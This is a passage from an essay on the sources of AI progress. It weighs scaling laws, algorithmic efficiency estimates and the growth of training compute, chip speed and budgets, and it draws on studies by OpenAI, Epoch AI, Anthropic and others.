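The forecast may also help bring about the growth it predicts. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that after Kaplan's results the field had trained larger and larger models, "expecting performance improvements". Ganguli and colleagues listed nine more language models, with 100 to 530 billion parameters, that companies in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States had announced by early 2022, with a cluster about a year after GPT-3. They thought prestige was one motive, since a very large model is also an advertisement.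 In 2017 Hestness and colleagues had already described a cycle in which better accuracy attracts users, who bring in more investment. Chip makers had similarly treated Moore's law as a schedule to meet.

This objection is right about the growth of models. If companies spend more because they expect larger models to be better, a chart of model sizes partly reflects their expectations, and extending the chart assumes that investors will stay convinced. But the amount companies spend does not determine how far the loss falls when compute rises tenfold. OpenAI could pay for GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but that did not ensure that the loss would land near the predicted line, and a large miss would have been expensive and embarrassing.

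Researchers' expectations have some influence on the scaling trend. When Baidu's largest language models began to fall short of it, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor training settings and searched for better ones until they had closed much of the gap. Ganguli and colleagues reported that developers similarly look for bugs when a larger model fails to improve. Because disappointing runs get more work than runs that match the forecast, published results probably fit the trend somewhat better than they would if developers trained each model only once. Tuning can only bring out what a network is already able to learn, so this effect is unlikely to explain a trend that spans many orders of magnitude.

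The shared expectation had a worse effect on how laboratories chose between more parameters and more text. From 2020 to early 2022, most trained their largest models on about 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had with GPT-3, so their results could not show that a smaller model trained on more text would have done better. Each new model of this kind made the practice look more established. DeepMind itself had trained Gopher that way at the end of 2020.

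## The case that better methods did most of the work

Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same training compute, so its advantage came from using that compute better. Some researchers think most progress in AI comes from better methods like this. In their view, chips and data are useful only when somebody invents a method that can turn them into a better program. For example, no amount of extra computing would have let Google's trillion-word table of counts connect "kitten" with "cat". McCarthy had raised a similar doubt about raw computing power in 1976.

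Evidence from older fields of computing gives this view some support. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which researchers ran logic-puzzle solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of puzzles, so two decades of better methods had helped about as much as two decades of better chips.

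### Measuring the gain in image recognition

A new neural network usually differs from an old one in size as well as design, so a higher score does not show how much the design helped. Researchers instead train the old and new methods to the same level of performance, then divide the old method's training compute by the new one's. The result is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If the old method took 100 trillion operations and the new one takes 25 trillion, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold.

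Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this measure to image recognition. Their target was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, where the right category was among its first five guesses for 79.1 percent of test photographs. They counted the operations that AlexNet and about a dozen later networks needed to reach this target, mostly using published code. The table shows the networks that held the efficiency record in turn.

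| Network | Year | Reduction in passes through the data | Reduction in arithmetic per pass | Total gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 times | 0.38 times | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 times | 5.5 times | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 2018 | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

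The compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. GoogLeNet, for example, did about 2.6 times as much arithmetic as AlexNet in each pass through the training data but needed far fewer passes to match its accuracy. Chips improving at the pace of Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold. Hernandez and Brown credited the gains mainly to a few inventions, such as leaving out many of the connections between units and adding shortcuts that let signals skip layers.

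The 44-fold figure depends on small choices about training. AlexNet came within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate gradually instead of in sudden steps, the measured gain often rose by a factor of two to four. Progress also varied by task. In translation, the 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 network to reach the same quality.

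Hernandez and Brown thought their measurement understated the contribution of methods because it started with AlexNet and left out the inventions that had made AlexNet possible. They guessed that enlarging an earlier game-playing network until it matched AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. This is a fair point, but it doesn't settle how far back the comparison should go. Almost any method saves an astronomical amount of compute compared with trying every possibility, and they accepted that such numbers may not mean much.

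"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (2020) multiplies growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency. Between 2012 and 2018, compute in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew 25-fold, so "effective compute" grew about 7.5 million-fold. By this count, better methods contributed much less than the increase in compute.

### Threefold and sixfold a year in language models

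Retraining old language models at modern sizes would be very expensive, so Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the gain from better methods using published results. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, amount of training text and perplexity on standard collections. They then modified Hoffmann's formula, which predicts loss from parameters and tokens, so that each parameter and token counted for more every year. A 2020 model would then perform like a larger 2015 model trained on more text. The best-fitting rate implied that the compute needed for a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, or fallen nearly threefold a year, with a margin of error from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

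At that rate, better methods would have produced a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, though Ho and colleagues warned that no two models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. Their study is often cited for how fast methods improve, but they attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to compute and data. Methods improved as compute grew, which makes their effects hard to separate.

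*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming instead of text prediction. Any single test is useful for only a year or two, because older models score close to zero on it and newer ones get nearly everything right. The paper therefore puts 38 tests and 179 models on one scale, with one number for each model's capability and one for each test's difficulty.

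To find how much of the rise came from compute, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained each generation in several sizes with the same recipe, so differences within a generation came mostly from compute. Capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). The best models gained another 0.297 units a year that compute did not explain. Matching that gain with compute alone would take a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, so better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year.

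Epoch AI, the research group where several of the researchers worked, presented a central estimate of a sixfold gain per year, but the uncertainty is very large. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Part of the rise since the 2024 study probably reflects a change in what the researchers measured. Test scores capture improvements from further training a finished language model to reason or follow instructions, but perplexity on a standard text does not.

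### The dispute over a sixtyfold rate

In December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gave a much higher estimate. For each level of capability, the analysis fits a line over time through the models that had reached that level with the least compute to date. The median line implies a 16-fold fall in compute each year. An average of the lines, weighted by the analyst's judgement, implies a fall of about 60-fold, or a halving every two months. The forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200.

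This rate measures how quickly developers can reproduce an existing level of capability, not how much methods improve the best new models. Developers can catch up faster through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. Suppose one laboratory spends 10²⁵ FLOP on a large model, and another spends 10²³ FLOP training a small model to match it by imitation. By this measure, methods have improved a hundredfold, although the small model could not have existed without the large one. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models for this reason. Their estimate also depends on which models they follow. It rose from sixfold to ninefold when they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

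A sceptic argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, that even the smaller figures mix up several different things. The essay, whose author admits to having no experience of training language models, puts the gain in the core learning method since 2018 at perhaps tenfold in total, apart from the Transformer itself. Its test case is nanochat, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. By Karpathy's figures, nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of training, while OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019. The essay guesses how this 600-fold saving might break down:

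- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning methods
- 2.5-fold from programming the chips more efficiently
- 8-fold from better training text

The individual factors are guesses, but they show why people disagree about how much methods contributed. Methods supplied a factor of 100 out of the total 600 if choosing better text counts as a method, but a factor of 5 if only the learning procedure does.

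The essay also describes how a company can count the same gain twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys so many more that they no longer work together well and the figure drops to 40 percent. Its engineers fix the problem and restore 60 percent. The company may record this as a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, even though it has already counted the full speed of the new chips as growth in compute. The author suspected that this explains part of an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the gain from better methods at about fourfold a year in 2025.

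*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply in the debate, cites published models. Muon, a recent change to the rule for adjusting parameters during training, gave about a twofold gain by itself. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, newer model families showed more than a tenfold gain over older ones without distillation or computer-generated text. A large gain on one test is consistent with the essay's figure, though, because better training text can help a lot on particular tests.

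### Gains that grow with scale

All of these estimates treat a better method as a fixed multiplier, worth the same to a small laboratory as to a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption. They trained three kinds of language model at several sizes:

- A modern Transformer had the standard improvements that researchers had adopted since 2017.
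- A stripped-down Transformer went back to four older components, including the way it marks the order of words.
- An LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the standard design before the Transformer. It reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward.

The improvements since 2017 were small, with most reducing compute by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains for all the changes since the LSTM predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but a small model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient. On a logarithmic plot of loss against compute, the modern and stripped-down Transformers followed nearly parallel lines, so the modern components reduced compute by about the same factor at every size.

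The LSTM's loss fell more slowly as compute increased. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger model. Extrapolating these trends to about 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Hoffmann's correction, which also matters more at large scale, reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes by about 2.6. The combined reduction is roughly 3,400-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it, measured in logarithms.

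The total is about a sixth of the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study, and it is smaller with less compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of inventions would have cut the compute needed by only a factor of about 20, less than the 32-fold improvement from ten years of Moore's law.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformers in the experiment had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's. It also depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs, and they acknowledged that a thorough search for better settings might narrow the gap. But the result challenges Baidu's advice to compare designs on small datasets and then scale up the best one, which makes sense only if the designs have equally steep lines. If the Transformer's line is steeper, small comparisons underrate the methods that matter most at larger scales.

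### Splitting a year's progress

Gains from compute and methods multiply, so the usual way to divide the credit is with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, as in the 2024 estimate, effective compute grows 4.1 × 3 = 12.3-fold. The base-10 logarithms are 0.61 for compute and 0.48 for methods, so methods get 44 percent of the credit. With the sixfold estimate from 2025, the logarithm for methods is 0.78 and their share is 56 percent, which means they contributed more than compute. The range from no gain to fiftyfold puts their share between zero and about three-quarters.

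Even a precise measurement of progress in methods is ambiguous when the gains depend on the scale of training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then uses new methods to train a better one on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. Effective compute has therefore grown tenfold, with a threefold gain from compute and about a 3.3-fold gain from methods.

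The company could instead test the new methods at the old scale. Suppose that a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP with the 2026 methods performs as well as one trained on 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the 2025 methods. The methods are then worth only 2.5-fold. Since 3 × 2.5 is 7.5 and not 10, a factor of about 1.3 remains, which the company obtained only because it had the new methods and the larger budget together. The split depends on who gets credit for that remainder:

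| Treatment of the remainder | Share for compute | Share for methods |
|---|---|---|
| All of it goes to methods | 48% | 52% |
| All of it goes to compute | 60% | 40% |
| Each gets half | 54% | 46% |

The 2024 study handled this kind of overlap with Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. With two factors, this gives the last row. It is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that it is the correct one.

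The ambiguity grows over many years. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate implies that if developers stopped inventing new methods and trained the same Transformer design with 4.1 times more compute every year, its advantage over an LSTM would still widen by about 63 percent a year. An analyst who used LSTMs as the baseline would credit methods with about a quarter of each year's progress, while one who used an ordinary Transformer would credit them with none.

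### Two laboratories' accounts in 2026

Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, had led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws with Sam McCandlish. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new records, and outside estimates of their compute had usually been too high. McCandlish said much the same as Kaplan on the day of the statement. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that he explained that more efficient training can produce a more capable model with the same compute or less.

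The statement is strong evidence that compute alone does not explain recent gains, because Anthropic knows how much compute it used. However, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP still allows over 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3, and the largest models may have exceeded it. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that "most" allows for such exceptions. Another noted that the figure includes the training that follows text prediction.

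Some of Kaplan's evidence concerns that later stage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss after learning to predict text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of test results. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, which a scaling law for text prediction does not cover. Reinforcement learning is a method, but it also uses compute, so models with equal loss after the first stage may have used different amounts of compute in total.

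Google DeepMind explained its own results differently. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment. The two accounts do not strictly conflict, because Kaplan described several years of growth at one company and DeepMind explained one unusually good model at another. Neither explanation includes a measured split like the one worked out above.

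### Experiments that need compute

The best objection to the case for methods is that researchers also need compute to find them. EfficientNet, the last step in the 44-fold gain, came partly from architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate networks and keeps the best designs. Hernandez and Brown counted only the compute of the final training run, so their figure leaves out the compute used in that search. Correcting Kaplan's advice on model size also took hundreds of training runs. The mistake had done little harm while models were small, so a laboratory that could afford only small models would have had neither a strong reason to look for it nor the means to find it.

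Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the relationship with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI systems. Doubling labour alone increases the rate of progress by about 46 percent (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), and doubling both inputs doubles the rate. Tadepalli used this equation to reinterpret METR's estimate that AI had caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. A company whose researchers get more done has a reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and when Tadepalli counted that extra compute separately, AI's share fell below half. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli argued that the conclusion did not depend on this particular equation.

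Kaplan accepted much of this reply. In his statement he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits methods with most of the recent growth. Both claims can be true if a laboratory can use less compute on each final training run while using a lot on the experiments behind it. Outsiders have had little information about how laboratories divide their compute. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing this allocation as one of three regular measures of progress.

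Access to compute does not explain which method researchers find. The Google team that introduced the Transformer in 2017 trained its largest version for three and a half days on eight GPUs. That figure excludes the compute used on designs that failed, and Google could afford to try many. But many companies and universities could also have paid for eight GPUs, and many of them had spent the previous years improving LSTMs.

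## How much of the growth in training compute Moore's law supplied

Google's largest Transformer took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train in 2017, according to OpenAI's analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. GPT-3 took about 40,000 times as much three years later. Computing power that doubled every two years would have grown less than threefold in that time.

People who disagree about what drove AI forward also disagree about why training compute grew. Moravec and Sutton started from the falling price of computing, while the argument from scaling laws depends on companies deciding to spend more. To compare the two causes, researchers had to estimate the training compute of many models and measure how fast computing got cheaper.

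### Estimating training compute from a paper

Few papers state how many operations a training run took, so researchers estimate the number from other details. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used two methods in OpenAI's post *AI and compute* (2018) and applied both to AlexNet.

One method counts the arithmetic. Training takes six FLOP for each step of multiplying and adding in the forward pass, and one image takes AlexNet about 0.75 billion such steps. The network went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

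0.75 billion × 6 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the training time. AlexNet trained for five to six days (about 475,000 seconds) on two GPUs with a top speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second each. Chips never reach their top speed for a whole run, and OpenAI assumed they reached a third of it:

2 × 1.58 trillion × 475,000 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

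The estimates rarely agree this well, and OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three. The fraction of top speed is a guess, and a later project often assumed 10 percent instead of 33. Google's paper on its 2016 translation system gave the training time of an experimental version, but the version in use took somewhere between 10 and 100 times as much compute. OpenAI therefore multiplied the experimental version's compute by 32, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Both methods count only the final training run, not the trial runs and failures before it.

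To find a doubling time, researchers take the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute, plot it against the publication date and fit a straight line. If the line rises by b units a year, compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ a year and the doubling time is about 3.6/b months. A slope of 0.2 means a doubling every 18 months, and a slope of 0.6 means one every six months. An estimate that is off by a factor of two moves a point by only 0.3 units, and the models span about 20 units between 1952 and 2022. Over a few years, though, the doubling time depends heavily on which models are included.

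### Two studies and their doubling times

Amodei and Hernandez found that training compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. They noted that doubling every two years, as under Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase. In the original wording of their post, which AI Impacts quotes, they used 18 months for Moore's law and got a twelvefold increase. On a logarithmic scale, sevenfold growth is 15 percent of the total and twelvefold is 20 percent, so the choice matters little. In a 2019 addendum on older systems, OpenAI found that compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and that the low-funding periods known as AI winters made little difference.

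OpenAI's trend was based on about 15 systems. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone models published since 1952. Each had to learn from data, include experimental results, improve on the best earlier performance and have some mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or use in a notable product. Models from 2020 onwards had not had time to collect citations, so the researchers used their own judgement. They then dropped five systems with unusually little compute, many of them in new areas such as poker.

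Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They separately analyzed a group of very large models, which began with AlphaGo in late 2015 and included GPT-3. These models used at least ten times as much compute as expected from earlier growth, and their compute doubled about every ten months.

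The first and last of these figures are less certain than the middle one. The trend before 2010 is based on only 19 models. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the very large models by eye, then looked for a statistical cut-off that gave the same selection, and they said they were not confident in the distinction. The trend for the very large models is based on only 16 models, and its doubling time could be anywhere from about 8 to 17 months.

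### Why the results differ

The two studies' results differ less than their headline figures suggest. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to their own 31 models from AlexNet to AlphaZero, roughly OpenAI's period, and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. The difference in the headline figures comes mostly from the years after 2017 and from the unusual programs at the end of OpenAI's chart, AlphaGo Zero and its relatives, which used most of their compute to generate the games they learned from. A very high point at the end of a short period makes the fitted line much steeper. By one estimate that Sevilla and colleagues cite, GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, two and a half years later. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have needed over 500 times as much.

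Their results contain a similar odd effect. For all models together, the doubling time was 3.7 months up to the end of 2017 and 4.5 months after it, but 5.7 months for the two periods combined. The combined trend line is flatter than the line for either period because the first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, some twenty times lower. The game-playing programs had pulled the end of the first line upward.

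Epoch AI, which Sevilla and several of his co-authors founded, repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. It defined frontier models more simply, as those among the ten largest at release. The growth rate still depended on whether AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, were included.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
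| OpenAI, about 15 well-known models | 2012–2017 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | 2012–2017 | 9.5 times | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, without the very large models | 2010–2022 | 4.3 times | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large models only | 2015–2022 | 2.3 times | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, all notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months |
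| Epoch AI, frontier models with both AlphaGo programs | 2018–2024 | 3.3 times | 7.0 months |
| Epoch AI, frontier models without them | 2018–2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5 times | 3.7 months |

Training compute for language models grew quickly partly because they started far below the largest game-playing systems and were catching up. They reached the same scale around 2020, and the compute used for the largest ones then grew about fivefold a year. Most of the longer periods in the table have a doubling time near six months, and none has one close to the two years of Moore's law.

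### The share of Moore's law

If training compute had kept doubling every 20 months, as it did before 2010, it would have grown about 150-fold from 2010 to 2022 (7.2 doublings). Instead it doubled every six months and grew about 17 million-fold (24 doublings), over 100,000 times as much. Measured in doublings, the older pace would account for 30 percent of the growth, and Moore's law alone, at one doubling every two years, would account for 25 percent.

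Sevilla and several co-authors gave a far higher total in Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), their summary of the research. It says that training compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010. That takes 33 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, but the same page reports a doubling time of five to six months. Rounding explains a little of the mismatch. The fitted doubling time for all models after 2010 was 5.6 months, which would give growth of about 55 million-fold, compared with 17 million-fold for a doubling time of six months.

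The rest probably comes from comparing an ordinary model of 2010 with the largest models of 2021 and 2022. The fitted line for all models rises from about 10¹⁵ FLOP in 2010 to 6 × 10²² in 2022, a 60-million-fold increase. But the older trend had reached only about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP by 2010, and the largest models of 2021 and 2022 took around 10²⁴, about five billion times as much. That ratio is the same order of magnitude as the published figure, but it includes the gap between record-setting and typical models as well as growth over time.

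Transistor counts also overstate what Moore's law contributed, because laboratories buy computing speed, and speed per dollar grew slightly more slowly. Epoch AI found that it doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Over twelve years, that gives about a 30-fold gain, or a fifth of the 24 doublings in training compute. The 26 GPUs in the dataset that researchers had used for machine learning improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that this was partly because laboratories had started to buy better GPU models, and that the chips themselves had not improved any faster than others. It also rejected "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's chief executive that GPUs become 25 times faster every five years, as a large overstatement.

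### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest language models of 2024, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Meta reported that training used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and about 31 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 78 days on the whole cluster.

| | AlexNet, 2012 | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 16,384 | 8,192 times | 13.0 |
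| Days of training | 5.5 | 78 | 14 times | 3.8 |
| Speed achieved per chip (FLOP per second) | 5.3 × 10¹¹ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 650 times | 9.3 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 76 million times | 26.2 |

Half of the doublings in training compute came from using more chips. Over twelve years, Moore's law would have made each chip 64 times as fast. The actual chips became 650 times as fast, so other sources supplied a further factor of about ten.

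Most of that factor probably came from designing chips for neural networks. AlexNet's GPUs used 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. Neural networks work nearly as well with much less precise numbers, so chip makers added support for 16-bit and 8-bit formats, which need smaller circuits and move less data. They also added tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that 16-bit numbers on tensor cores run about ten times as fast as 32-bit numbers without them. The gain is much larger on some chips, such as the H100, which Epoch AI says is 59 times as fast in an 8-bit whole-number format. Chip makers can get most of this gain only once, because the numbers cannot keep getting shorter. Moore's law helped supply the transistors for tensor cores, but engineers had to choose to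 use them that way, as the National Research Council had suggested in 2011.

The number of chips rose in steps. From 2012 to 2014, most of the large results that OpenAI examined used between one and eight GPUs, because few laboratories had the software to train on more. From 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100. Beyond that, splitting each batch of examples among more GPUs brought little benefit until researchers found ways to use much larger batches and chip makers improved the connections between chips. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google project that used 800 GPUs in 2016 with the 16,384 used to train Llama 3.1. The comparison makes the earlier project look slightly more advanced than it was, because it used its GPUs to train 12,800 small networks and pick the best design, and training a single network on thousands of chips is much harder.

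Epoch AI measured the same three causes across the largest models since 2018. Chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27 percent of the growth, more chips for 40 percent and longer runs for 33 percent. A yearly factor of 1.41 is a doubling every two years, so the chips in the largest training runs got faster at the pace of Moore's law. The remaining growth, roughly three-quarters, came from using more chips and running them for longer. The split depends somewhat on the starting date. When Epoch AI started from 2017, chip speed grew 1.6-fold a year.

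### The growth of training budgets

Larger budgets paid for more chips and longer training runs, so they are not a separate cause of the growth in compute. They also paid for part of the rise in chip speed, because the fastest chips became more expensive. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's 2025 GB300 chip has about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. A buyer therefore got about 37 times as much computing per dollar.

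Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of a model's final training run had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a margin of error from 2.0 to 2.9. They studied 41 models that were among the ten largest of their time. Because a laboratory can reuse its chips, they counted only electricity and the value the chips lost during each run, assuming that chips lose about 28 percent of their value in a year as better ones come out. Estimates based on cloud rental prices for the same chips gave almost the same growth rate, but costs about twice as high.

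Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, while the hardware cost $800 million to buy. OpenAI needed access to all of that hardware to train the model, so the purchase price is a better guide to who could compete. By OpenAI's estimate, the most expensive hardware used for a training run in 2018 had cost only a few million dollars.

If the training compute of frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year while their cost grew 2.4-fold, higher spending accounts for about 61 percent of the growth, measured in logarithms. Cheaper chips account for only about 22 percent if GPU price-performance improved about 1.38-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues used. The remaining 17 percent or so probably includes the one-time gain from 16-bit numbers, which that rate leaves out, and some error from combining two studies with different models and dates.

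Spending accounts for a larger share of the growth between two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute to train. The hardware cost of developing each model, including experiments, rose about 22-fold, from $4 million to $90 million, so a dollar bought about three times as much compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending supplied nearly three-quarters of the growth.

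Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2, enough to account for all of the growth in compute. About three-quarters of that growth comes from higher spending and one-quarter from better performance per dollar.

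That quarter is an average across very different years and buyers. Epoch AI found that price-performance hardly improved between early 2023 and the middle of 2024, then about doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about two and a half times as much performance in Google's TPU v6e as in Nvidia's GB300.

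The fivefold growth rate is uncertain because companies have stopped publishing the details outsiders use to estimate compute. Epoch AI gives a range of four- to sixfold. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times AlexNet's. But Kaplan said in December 2026 that outside estimates of the compute used for Anthropic's models had usually been too high, which suggests that the recent part of the trend may be too steep. Even if compute grew only fourfold a year, Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would supply only a quarter of the growth.

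### Consequences for the four views

Training compute followed Moore's law until 2010, which is compatible with Moravec's claim that AI researchers' computers stayed near 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990. Sevilla and colleagues' trend line passes through roughly 10⁶ FLOP in 1960 and 10¹¹ in 1990. At one operation per instruction, a 1-MIPS machine would need about a second for the 1960 figure and about a day for the 1990 figure. Researchers could therefore have produced the entire rise by running the same slow machines for longer.

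After 2010, the price of computing is a poor guide to how much the largest laboratories used. Sutton assumed a hundredfold increase in ten years, but doubling every six months gives a million-fold increase. General methods therefore had far more computation to use than he assumed, which supports his conclusion. However, most of the increase came from companies spending more, while his essay attributed it to falling prices. Brooks warned in 2019 that researchers could no longer count on Moore's law. He was right that chips alone would not deliver the growth, but larger budgets sustained it for at least seven more years.

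These figures most strongly support the view that laboratories can plan larger models from scaling laws, because someone had to justify budgets that grew much faster than prices fell. But scaling laws cannot explain how the growth started. Training compute began growing faster around 2010, a decade before Kaplan's formulas, and the compute of the largest models grew fastest before 2018. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that early experiments were small compared with the machines already available, so researchers could expand quickly until they passed about 10²² FLOP and needed purpose-built clusters.

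The figures also support the emphasis on data, although none of these studies was designed to measure its role. AlexNet trained on 108 million images, counting repeats, and Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, roughly 140,000 times as many examples. The arithmetic per example rose only 540-fold. About two-thirds of the 26 doublings in training compute between the two models therefore went into processing more examples, though the comparison is rough because images and tokens are very different.

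Counting operations cannot show whether better methods mattered more than compute, since a bad method can use as many operations as a good one. But better methods also contributed to the growth in compute. OpenAI attributed the growth up to 2018 mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel, and to their willingness to pay for them. A company with the money for 16,384 GPUs in 2012 could not have trained one network on all of them, because nobody yet knew how to divide the work.

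## What neural networks lacked before 2012

AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012 using backpropagation, a training method that was more than twenty years old. By the mid-1980s, several research groups had found that it could train networks with multiple layers. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a convolutional network that read handwritten postcode digits, and AlexNet was essentially a much larger version of that design.

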